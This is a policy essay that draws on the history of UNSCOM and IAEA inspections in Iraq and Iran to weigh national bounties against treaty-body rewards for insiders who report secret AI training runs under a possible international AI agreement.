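After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles, while the IAEA dealt with nuclear weapons. Four years later the inspectors still lacked a full account. The dates in the table come from the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), which includes a report by UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekéus.

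| Date in 1995 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 July | Iraq admits making biological agents for offensive use but denies putting them into weapons |
| 17 July | Saddam Hussein threatens to end cooperation if the UN does not move towards lifting sanctions |
| 7 August | Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programs, leaves for Jordan |
| 14 August | Iraq drops its deadline for ending cooperation |
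| 17 August | Iraq admits filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents |
| 20 August | Inspectors collect more than half a million pages of documents from a farm |
| 22 August | Ekéus interviews Kamel in Amman |

Iraq made its most important admission five days before the inspectors interviewed Kamel. Its leaders presumably expected him to reveal everything, so they confessed first and blamed him for the concealment. His defection therefore helped the inspectors before he told them anything, though a junior technician's defection would have alarmed Iraq's leaders less.

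According to UNSCOM's *Note for the File*, the interview lasted about three hours. Kamel agreed that there had been 25 biological warheads, but this was weak confirmation because Ekéus had suggested the number. Kamel himself claimed that Saddam's guards had hidden two missile launchers. He also said that a document the IAEA had received by fax was fake, which the agency's representative had already concluded.

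Kamel also told them that "all weapons - biological, chemical, missile, nuclear were destroyed". He was largely right, since investigators found no stockpiles after the 2003 invasion. But UNSCOM could not rely on his statement, because Iraq had destroyed weapons without inspectors present in 1991 and then falsified the totals. It declared that it had destroyed 89 missiles when it had destroyed 83, to conceal that it had been making its own engines.

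The documents from the farm gave inspectors evidence that did not depend on Kamel's honesty. When inspectors confronted Iraq with some of the papers, it admitted a much larger program to make the nerve agent VX. But Iraq had chosen what to leave out, and an expert told PBS that the papers described the biological work as research and contained nothing about putting agents into warheads. Even so, UNSCOM reported in December that the new information had "greatly expedited" its work (United Nations, 1995).

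Kamel returned to Iraq in February 1996, and Iraqi gunmen killed him within days.

### American eavesdropping through UNSCOM

UNSCOM relied on foreign intelligence from the start. The Washington Post's *Nuclear Needles in an Iraqi Haystack* (1992) attributed the inspectors' successes to leads such as defectors' tips and satellite photographs. The harm came when the governments that had helped the inspectors began to get information from them.

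In 1996 and 1997, UNSCOM inspectors carried equipment that recorded the coded radio traffic of Saddam's closest security forces. They sent the recordings to Britain, Israel and the United States for analysis, according to *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999). UNSCOM had a legitimate reason to listen because it was trying to learn how Iraq hid its weapons, but the same recordings could help a foreign government that wanted to attack Saddam.

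In *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999), American officials said that the intelligence was a by-product of the inspections. In March 1999 The Washington Post reported that American agents had also used UNSCOM as cover for three years without its knowledge. A White House spokesman replied that everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM (CBS News, *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*). Richard Butler, Ekéus's successor, denied that the inspectors had facilitated spying, according to the Institute for Public Accuracy.

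The inspections had stopped by then. On 16 December 1998 the United States and Britain began bombing Iraq after Butler reported that it was obstructing his teams. FAIR, an American media watchdog, notes that Butler withdrew the inspectors for their safety and that Iraq did not expel them. The press reports in January included a claim that intelligence obtained through UNSCOM had helped the United States choose its targets. The Arms Control Association wrote that the reports might have "fatally undermined" UNSCOM's credibility.

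Iraq was already obstructing inspections and had been bombed before the spying reports appeared, so the reports did not cause the breakdown. But they gave Iraq a strong argument against letting UNSCOM back in. A UN panel recommended using UN employees as inspectors wherever possible, rather than experts on loan from governments, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999, but inspectors did not return until November 2002. American intelligence received Curveball's false reports during that gap, when no inspector could check his story in Iraq.

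### The papers on Iran's alleged weapons studies

In 2005 the IAEA learned of papers that seemed to describe Iranian work on a nuclear warhead. They ran to more than a thousand pages and covered uranium processing, high explosives and a redesign of the Shahab 3 missile's nose to hold a new payload, according to the IAEA (2011). Common Dreams (2008), a progressive news site that doubted the papers, reported that American intelligence had obtained them in 2004, mostly as electronic files allegedly stolen from an Iranian researcher's laptop. The original source was still unknown, so outsiders could not tell whether anybody had been paid.

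The agency presented the material to Iran between February and May 2008. Iran replied with a 117-page assessment that confirmed some names of people, places and organisations but dismissed the allegations as based on forgeries. Common Dreams' *IAEA Conceals Evidence Iran Documents Were Forged* (2009) pointed out that the papers lacked security markings and complained that the agency had examined such details much more carefully in the forged Niger uranium papers.

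The suppliers' secrecy made this objection hard to settle. In *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the IAEA Board*, ElBaradei said that much of the material had reached the agency only in electronic form and that he could not give Iran copies. An electronic file has no ink, paper or original stamp to examine. In another statement, he asked the suppliers to let him share the documents and asked Iran to identify which parts were true.

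To test the information, IAEA staff also questioned the supplying state about its forensic work and sources, interviewed people involved in the nuclear trade, and collected information from more than ten other states. In September 2009 the agency still had "no concrete proof" of an Iranian weapons program, according to its *Press Statement* (2009). By November 2011 it judged the information "overall, credible" because the technical details, people and dates were consistent.

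Agreement between governments is strong evidence only if their sources are independent. Suppose an allegation has an even chance of being true, and a government is three times as likely to report it if it is true as if it is false. One report raises the chance to 75 percent. Two more independent reports raise it to 96 percent, but if all three governments are repeating the same laptop files, it stays at 75 percent. If inspectors cannot learn where each government got its information, they may not know which figure applies.

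In July 2015, when Iran completed a nuclear deal with six world powers, it also agreed to help the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) answer the remaining questions about Iran's nuclear program. The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) gives the results.

| What the agency tested | What it found |
|---|---|
| Workshops named in the papers | Inspectors visited two, and their equipment matched the descriptions |
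| An explosives experiment in "the region of" Marivan | It took place at a location called "Marivan" instead |
| Work on a neutron source to start a nuclear explosion | One piece of evidence was weaker than the agency had thought |
| A supposed explosives chamber at the Parchin military site | The chamber was not there in 2015, but satellite images suggested a large cylinder in 2000 |

The workshops showed only that whoever wrote the papers knew of real places, as Curveball had. Parchin was more revealing, because Iran claimed to have stored chemicals for explosives in the building there and the samples did not support this. The agency also said that Iran's construction at the site since 2012 had seriously undermined inspectors' ability to carry out checks.

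The IAEA concluded that Iran had an organisation suitable for coordinating weapons work before the end of 2003 and ran computer models of a nuclear explosive until 2009. It found no credible signs of weapons work after 2009 and no diversion of nuclear material. These findings supported the main allegation in the papers without proving that every page was genuine. The inquiry took ten years, and the agency needed Iran's cooperation to finish it.

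### Natanz

A tip about a large building is easier to test. In August 2002 an Iranian exile group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, publicly described an underground nuclear facility at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. The group wanted to overthrow Iran's government, just as the Iraqi National Congress wanted to overthrow Saddam. But inspectors could check the Natanz claim without relying on the group's word, and when they went there in February 2003 they found a centrifuge plant under construction.

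The construction was not clearly a violation, because the rules Iran then followed did not require it to declare a plant until 180 days before bringing in nuclear material. Iran accepted an earlier deadline that same February.

In 2003 and 2004 the agency's inspectors confirmed that Iran had breached its obligations by using undeclared nuclear material in experiments since the late 1970s or early 1980s, including some that separated plutonium. In October 2003 Iran promised full disclosure. In December it signed an agreement giving inspectors wider access, and applied it until February 2006. The tip led to about two years of better cooperation, though Iran was also under pressure from the United States, which had just invaded Iraq.

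### When a purchased tip helps inspectors

None of these cases is known to have begun with an advertised reward. Kamel received asylum in Jordan, and the exiles had political aims. But the agency would face the same problems with a tip that the State Department had bought, and it might never learn about the payment.

A purchased tip is most useful when it leads inspectors to something they can examine themselves, such as a building, a metal part or a set of records. They also need access before the accused state can move or clean it. Inspectors had both at Natanz, but at Parchin they waited more than three years for access after their first request.

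The supplier also has to accept that the inspectors may prove it wrong. In 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, rejected the American claim that Iraq had restarted its nuclear program. The United States invaded anyway, but his finding made the agency more credible when it later judged information on Iran to be genuine.

An accused state cooperates less when it has reason to think that inspectors are working for the state that supplied the intelligence. Inspectors can reduce that fear by accepting intelligence without giving any back, but they cannot prevent a supplier from leaking its claims to the press or bombing a site they have just visited.

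A public offer of $20 million also lets Iran describe any new tip to the agency as paid testimony, even one from an engineer who sought no reward. The United States could answer some of that criticism by telling the agency confidentially whether it had paid an informant and how much.

### Iran's accusation against Rafael Grossi

On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found Iran in breach of its inspection obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and Iranian officials said the finding had given it a pretext. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in July.

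In August 2026 Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said inspectors could not enter the bombed sites until there was an agreed procedure for wartime inspections, according to Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026). On 5 November he accused Grossi of passing information to Iran's enemies and becoming part of the enemy, according to Anadolu Agency's *İran*.

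Eslami made that accusation one day before the United States announced its reward, so the reward cannot have caused it. The agency had little recent information about the bombed sites to pass on, but older building plans could still help someone choose a target. The eavesdropping in Iraq gives the fear some basis, but it does not show that Grossi has done anything similar.

In November Iran reaffirmed its commitment to resume inspections once legal and practical conditions allowed, according to The New Indian Express' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). By the end of the month Eslami was again rejecting the UN nuclear agency's demands and seeking condemnation of the American and Israeli strikes, as Deccan Chronicle's *Iran Rejects IAEA Inspection Demands, Seeks Condemnation of US-Israeli Strikes* (2026) reported.

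If a reward now revealed the location of the enrichment plant at Isfahan and the United States bombed the plant instead of waiting for inspectors, Iran would have a strong reason to believe that any location it showed inspectors could become a target. The United States could reduce that fear by promising that, after reporting a site to the agency, it would not attack the site while inspectors were seeking access. Iran would have little reason to trust such a promise during the war, but might find it easier to believe as part of an agreement to end the fighting.

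## National bounties and treaty-body rewards for people inside AI programs

Inspectors in Iran can weigh uranium and swab walls for traces of it. If rival states agreed to limit AI development, their inspectors would have much less to measure. A *training run*, the long computation that produces an AI model, leaves files that an operator can copy or delete in minutes, but the people who worked on it would still know what it was.

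As of early December 2026, no government is publicly known to have offered a reward for information on a foreign AI program. The closest case is the State Department's $10 million offer for Zhang Yu, but Greig reported that the reward is for information on his whereabouts, and the department accuses him of hacking, not of building AI.

Governments could create such a reward in two ways. In a *national bounty*, one state offers money under its own law for information on another state. In a *treaty-body reward*, an international organisation pays under rules that all parties to an agreement have accepted.

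### What only an insider might know

Governments can watch AI development from outside by counting chips, metering data centres' electricity use and looking for new buildings in satellite photographs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of checking compliance with rules on large-scale AI. Three depend on equipment: security features inside chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The others depend on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and national intelligence. The paper judged that a cheating state could probably get around the equipment until researchers improved it a great deal. Whistleblower programs could start sooner, but nobody knows how reliable they would be.

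Drawing on their analysis and other work, the table shows which people could expose a violation that equipment might miss.

| Hidden activity | Why equipment might miss it | Who would know |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory declares one training run and carries out another | The chips use about as much power either way | Researchers on the run, managers, and the engineers who faked the records |
| Part of a known data centre does secret work | Declared jobs only look a little slow | Staff who run the data centre |
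| A whole data centre is secret | It may be underground or look like an ordinary factory | Builders, guards, accountants, and suppliers of chips and electricity |
| Researchers find a much more efficient training method | The experiments may need only a few chips | A handful of researchers |

A better training method is the hardest of these to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the innovations behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had produced about half of those innovations with less computing power than eight H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Eight H100s draw less than six kilowatts, about as much as two or three electric kettles, so satellites would not detect them. Yet a method that halved the computation needed for a powerful model would weaken every limit based on counting chips.

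Many ideas that work on a few chips fail at full scale. A state that wanted to be sure an idea worked would need a larger test, which monitoring equipment has a better chance of detecting. Insiders are therefore most useful early, before the project's use of chips would reveal it.

The chance of a report also rises with the number of insiders. Suppose everyone who knows about a secret training run has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff. If 287 people knew, the chance of at least one report would be 1 − 0.99²⁸⁷, or about 94 percent. If only the 85 core contributors knew, it would be 57 percent, and if ten people knew, about 10 percent. The 1 percent is invented, and a cheating state would pick loyal people and watch them, so the real chances could be much lower.

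AI could shrink the group further by doing the researchers' work. Scher expects that a secret project, which today needs both experts and chips, will then need only chips. Some people would still be involved, such as electricians and the officials who gave the order. Baker and colleagues suggest that governments could require AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A state could remove that behaviour, but the people who removed it would then know about the violation.

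*Distributed training* splits one run among many small sites to avoid a conspicuous data centre. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) argues that whistleblower programs suit this threat because each extra site involves more people who could report it. The programs also need no new hardware, so they would cover chips already in use.

### What existing proposals would give informants

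Wasil and colleagues (2024) described their survey, *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, as an initial step. Later proposals are more specific about informants but differ on paying them.

Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, proposed asylum guarantees and reporting channels that would work even under intense state surveillance. They thought governments could set up such a program in less than a year. Baker and colleagues also mentioned asylum and listed financial rewards among several ways to motivate staff. They warned that rewards could attract false accusations and suggested paying only when someone else can confirm the claim.

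The most detailed treaty text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Its draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would forbid governments to dismiss, prosecute or imprison informants or cancel their visas. It would void any confidentiality contract that stopped them from reporting, and promise them and their families asylum and travel documents.

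The draft mentions "incentives" for informants but has no clause on payment. One of MIRI's notes suggests that states could offer "financial incentives" to whistleblowers, while another warns that compensation "may be seen as paying citizens to defect on their own countries". That warning applies more strongly to a national bounty, because a rival state pays it.

Proposals from 2026 are more supportive of paying informants. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that money played a moderate role in about eight of its 30 cases (27 percent), although rewards were rarely available. It recommends giving informants a share of any penalty and letting them report anonymously through a lawyer. Scher suggests modelling rewards on the SEC's awards of 10 to 30 percent and offering asylum to the informant's family. The paper on distributed training proposes extending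 the same percentages from chip smuggling to unauthorised training runs.

An award set as a percentage of a fine would not work against a state laboratory, because nobody can fine one. A treaty body would therefore need to offer fixed rewards from a fund that the parties had paid into in advance, so each government would help pay for tips against itself.

The 27 percent figure also suggests that money alone would seldom be enough. AI engineers are often well paid, unlike the North Korean programmers in Yanji, who kept little of what they earned. An engineer frightened by what her laboratory is building may mainly want assurance that nobody will arrest her husband.

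### How China and the United States already guard their AI work

China now controls its AI engineers somewhat as it controls its nuclear scientists. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report, says that since early 2026 China has limited foreign travel by leading specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. By September, the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed Beijing's approval for even short trips abroad. 정's *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한* (2026) notes that China had previously restricted university researchers, nuclear scientists and staff of state-owned companies.

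China's wider travel rules took effect on 15 September 2026. The government can now stop citizens from leaving if it thinks they endanger "industrial or technological security", according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). It can also bar people who do something illegal abroad from leaving for six months to three years after they return. RYT9's *จีนยกระดับกฎควบคุมเดินทาง* (2026), a Thai article based on a Kyodo report, says the rules are aimed at technology executives and engineers, including Chinese citizens who work for foreign companies. It is not yet clear how officials will enforce the rules.

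These controls weaken both kinds of reward. A trip abroad is the safest time to contact a foreign government or an international body, and an engineer whose children cannot leave has little use for an offer to relocate the family. Shahram Amiri, the Iranian scientist who went home after a year in the United States, seems to have cared more about being with his son than about $5 million. The rules may also backfire. Bloomberg noted that they could force specialists with global ambitions to choose between staying in China and going abroad early in their careers. If some left, rivals could more easily meet Chinese AI researchers, though not ones who know about current projects.

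Public accusations from abroad may also draw a government's attention to its own companies. In *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, Stan (2026) reported that China's regulator was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot, two laboratories that the American company Anthropic had named. The investigation concerned data that may have reached Anthropic, so China seems to have been protecting its own information rather than Anthropic's.

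American agencies have warned companies about outsiders who copy their models. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) accuses six Chinese firms of *distillation*, or training a model on another model's answers. The agencies recommended defences and said the firms had extracted billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process.

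The State Department could not easily offer a reward for information on this copying under its hacking clause, because the agencies said only that the firms had probably acted with the Chinese government's awareness, not that it had directed them.

The advisory caused diplomatic friction even though it offered no money. The Chinese embassy rejected it as a deliberate attack on China's progress in AI, according to Сизов (2026), *США стверджують, що Alibaba та DeepSeek «систематично» викрадали моделі штучного інтелекту*. President Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet in Washington a few weeks later. An advertisement offering DeepSeek's staff $10 million would have provoked China much more.

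### A national bounty without an agreement

The best argument for the United States offering such a reward while no treaty limits AI is that it might bring earlier warning of something dangerous. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, want states to deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project aimed at using AI to dominate other countries. They are especially worried about AI that does AI research without human help, which they think could compress ten years of progress into one.

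A threat of sabotage deters a state only if its rivals would notice the project in time. They can easily see a large data centre in the desert, but they may not know its purpose. An engineer could tell them that AI had taken over the research there, which is the fact their strategy depends on. Fear of such a disclosure could also discourage a government from starting the project.

But the same tip could lead to a mistaken attack. An engineer may know how many chips a run uses without knowing how capable the model will be, and Scher notes that even developers cannot reliably predict this. A fabricator could also describe a real data centre and invent what happened inside, as Curveball did with Iraqi buildings. Hendrycks and his colleagues want the other side to expect quick sabotage, which would leave less time to check the story.

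If no rule prohibited the training run, the bounty would also be hard to distinguish from buying trade secrets. The facts that prove a run is important, such as its size, data and training method, are also what a competitor would like to copy. Algorithmic secrets are often small enough for a person to remember. Even if American officials wanted only a warning, they would have little reason to ignore a useful technique that a source sent them.

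China could easily offer rewards of its own, and the United States might have more to lose. Hendrycks and his colleagues point out that a crash program to build superintelligence in the United States would have to employ many Chinese nationals. A Chinese reward for information from American laboratories would lead security officers to scrutinize those people most closely. If the officers removed them from important work because of their relatives or nationality, they would repeat the harm that James Angleton's search for moles did to the CIA's Russian specialists.

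The one real advantage of public advertising over secret recruitment is that it can reach an insider the CIA has never heard of. But it also reveals to the other government exactly which secrets to guard, and China already guards its AI staff closely. The State Department would also need new legislation or a very loose reading of existing law. Without an agreement, an AI bounty would work mainly as open espionage, and the case for it is weak unless a government has good reason to fear an immediate danger.

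### A national bounty under an agreement

Under a treaty that limited training runs, the engineer would be reporting a violation. Hendrycks and his colleagues call a treaty without verification toothless, because each side would suspect the other of secret work and continue its own. Insiders could reduce that suspicion, and a bounty might bring forward some whom the other checks had missed.

Rewards could also slow cheating, because a government worried about informants would have to tell fewer people about the project and split the work into separate parts. This would hamper a project that the treaty already forbade, which makes the strategy easier to defend than causing suspicion in a lawful laboratory.

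MIRI's draft treaty would protect people who give credible information in good faith to the treaty's organisation "or a Party", meaning any member government. Read literally, this would protect a Chinese engineer who reported a secret training run directly to Washington, and China would break the treaty by prosecuting her. If she were paid, China might be able to argue that she had not acted in good faith. It is hard to imagine the US or China accepting this clause, since it would legalise much of the other's spying.

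Another clause forbids members to fund or procure prohibited research, so a state that paid an engineer for the code of a banned training method might itself be in breach. Paying her only to report that the method existed would be legally safer. The terms of any bounty could therefore exclude code, models and data and cover only the place, date and size of a training run.

False tips would be at least as dangerous under this draft as without a treaty. The draft allows any member that has "credible evidence" of prohibited work to take protective action, including hacking, seizing chips or destroying equipment by force. Such action is a last resort, but a member may take it before the treaty's council reviews it. If one state could buy the evidence, judge it credible and then attack, the accused state would have reason to see the bounty as preparation for war. Iran already says something similar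 about the American offer.

### What a treaty body could offer instead

People proposed asking citizens to report on their own governments long before AI was a concern. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who left the American atomic bomb project during the Second World War, called the idea *societal verification*. He wanted disarmament treaties to make it a citizen's right and duty to report violations to an international authority. Nuclear agreements did not include this provision, and MIRI notes that the IAEA's inspection system does not protect informants.

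An AI treaty could begin with a duty not to punish people who report to the treaty body. Each member would exempt only these reports from its laws on espionage, trade secrets and confidentiality. Selling the same facts to a rival state would remain a crime, which would avoid the problem in the MIRI draft.

**Narrow questions** would make that promise easier to accept. Baker and colleagues suggest that a laboratory regularly send relevant staff to a nearby building that the inspectors have secured. Each employee would read the laboratory's declarations about his own work on a computer whose screen neither side's officials could see, and could then say whether they were accurate. The treaty would fix the questions in advance, and he could not hand over models, data or code. If inspectors pressed him for trade secrets, he could tell his employer.

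These visits would protect informants better than a secure website. Baker and colleagues explain that tools such as Tor do not help someone whose room has a camera or whose computer has spyware. If everyone visits for the same length of time, security officers cannot identify an informant by watching the door. They could still narrow the search if the inspectors acted on something only ten people knew.

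The treaty body would pay only after its own inspectors had confirmed the report. The training run might be over by the time they arrived, so they would need other evidence, such as chips at an undeclared address or power records that did not match the declared work. They could also repeat part of the declared computation and check whether it gave the declared result. The standard of proof should allow for deleted files, because otherwise a government that cheated could prevent confirmation by deleting them quickly.

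An informant might need to leave long before inspectors finished, so the treaty body should pay for safe exit whether or not it later pays a reward. Governments have admitted useful foreigners before. A 1949 American law let the CIA bring in up to 100 defectors and their immediate families a year, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union. Asylum in a country other than the rival state would make the informant look less like a defector.

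Money can also help prevent violations. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the International Science and Technology Center gave weapons scientists peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills elsewhere. An AI agreement would put some researchers out of work, and paying them to do something else might prevent more violations than rewards would reveal.

#### Would a state keep its promise?

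A government that secretly broke the limit on AI training would probably also break its promise to protect the person who revealed it. It could hide its retaliation by charging her with tax fraud or corruption. The duty not to punish informants therefore needs conditions that outsiders can check.

If the treaty body regularly met every relevant engineer, it would have a list of names and could ask about anyone who stopped coming. A government could send actors or leave out the engineers who knew most. Inspectors could check people's publications and test whether they had the knowledge their jobs required, and the actors might reveal the deception. None of this would uncover a secret laboratory whose staff were not on the list.

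Governments could also use travel to test a promise of safe exit before signing anything. If China let listed AI engineers and their families spend a month abroad without asking permission, its promise would be believable. Its September 2026 rules move in the opposite direction, so a foreign government would be right to doubt such a promise today.

The duty would also be difficult for the United States, which would have to protect an American engineer who told an international body, perhaps with Chinese staff, about a secret run at a military contractor. Scher suggests that leaders publicly declare secret AI work a serious offence even when a superior has ordered it. As a precedent, he cites CIA director James Schlesinger's 1973 order that employees report activities outside the agency's charter. Such a declaration would not bind prosecutors the way a change in the espionage laws would.

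Negotiators would also need to resolve a conflict in the MIRI draft. One clause requires the treaty body to pass all the information it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. Another requires it to protect informants' identities and disclose them only when strictly necessary, but the draft does not specify which clause takes precedence. If a Chinese engineer reported her laboratory, the treaty body might pass her report to Beijing. The body should remove names and identifying details before sharing anything, and withhold them from both governments.

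### The two kinds of reward compared

The table assumes that an agreement is in force and that the treaty body follows the design above.

| | National bounty | Treaty-body reward |
|---|---|---|
| Access to insiders | Anyone who sees the offer, including people in states outside the agreement | Mainly people whom the accused state allows to attend |
| Credibility | Other states may think that the buyer invented or coached the source | Inspectors can test the claim under rules that the accused state accepted |
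| Informant's safety | A spy at home, with relocation only if the buyer chooses | Legal protection, but only if the home state honours it |
| Leakage of secrets | The buyer gains from learning as much as it can | Fixed questions limit the loss, though the body's staff could still leak |
| Escalation | Invites bounties in return, and the buyer may act alone | Lower, because the finding goes to a council, which may also do nothing |

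The treaty-body reward does better than a national bounty on everything except access. Its weakness on access is serious because the most dangerous violation is a secret project whose staff never meet an inspector. Baker and colleagues point out that even the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies.

### An engineer finds an undeclared training run

Suppose an agreement limits large training runs, and an engineer maintains the network of a data centre in western China. The government has declared that the centre only runs finished models for customers. Each request to a finished model usually needs only a small group of chips. But for six weeks she has seen constant heavy traffic among thousands of chips, which is typical of training.

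To answer an American bounty, she must first find a safe way to send a message. She cannot easily travel or be sure that the account she is writing to is really American. Suppose she manages to send the centre's address and a graph of the traffic. American analysts already know from satellite images that the building exists and uses a lot of cooling, so they ask for more, and a second message doubles her risk.

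The United States can then accuse China publicly, in which case China will deny it and start looking for the source. It can also give the tip to the treaty body, which may struggle to assess an anonymous graph, or sabotage the centre. The source might wait years to learn whether the Secretary of State will pay her, and her husband and daughter would still need permission to leave.

If a treaty-body reward exists, she goes to the inspectors' building when her turn comes, as everyone on the network team does. She reads the declaration for her data centre and marks it as inaccurate for the past six weeks. She takes no documents and sends no messages. The inspectors select her centre and three others for extra checks so that the choice does not point to her. At her centre, the power records and a repeat of the declared computation do not match. The body confirms a violation and owes her a reward.

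This account depends on China sending her to the building and admitting the inspectors. Under the MIRI draft, a short-notice inspection would need the consensus of the treaty's council, so one member could block it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. An AI treaty should copy that rule, because otherwise the engineer could take the risk without an inspection following.

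She might also be wrong, because the traffic could come from a large weather simulation that someone forgot to declare. In that case, the treaty body would have wasted an inspection and China would have to correct its declaration. If the United States had paid for the same tip and acted on it, it would have sabotaged a centre for running a weather simulation.

Without an agreement, only a national bounty could pay her, and her own country would have a much stronger claim that she was selling its secrets. An American engineer who noticed the same traffic in Virginia should get the same visit, questions and protection under an agreement.

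### Combining them

States will keep spying on each other's AI programs whatever a treaty provides. The most they could promise is to use what they learn in a less dangerous way. For example, they could pledge to pass every relevant tip to the treaty body and take no action of their own for, say, 60 days. But no one could check whether a state had passed on all its tips, and intelligence agencies dislike sharing anything that might expose a source, so they might hand over summaries too vague for inspectors to use.

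A better hybrid would build the pledge into the terms of the bounty. The United States could announce that it would pay $20 million for information on a prohibited training run, but only to someone who had reported it to the treaty body and whose report the inspectors had confirmed. Informants would then have a financial reason to go to the inspectors. China could see from the terms that the money was for exposing violations, not for stealing code. The offer would give the United States no exclusive information, which is the main reason China might tolerate it and Washington might refuse to make it.

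This would not help staff at a secret laboratory, who could not visit the inspectors and might not trust any website. To reach them, the treaty body would need offices abroad and the power to accept a report from anyone who came to one. National bounties without these conditions might still make sense for information about countries that had refused to join the agreement, since those countries would have accepted neither inspectors nor a duty to protect informants. Even then, the state offering the bounty should ask for the training run's location and size, and should refuse the model and the code.
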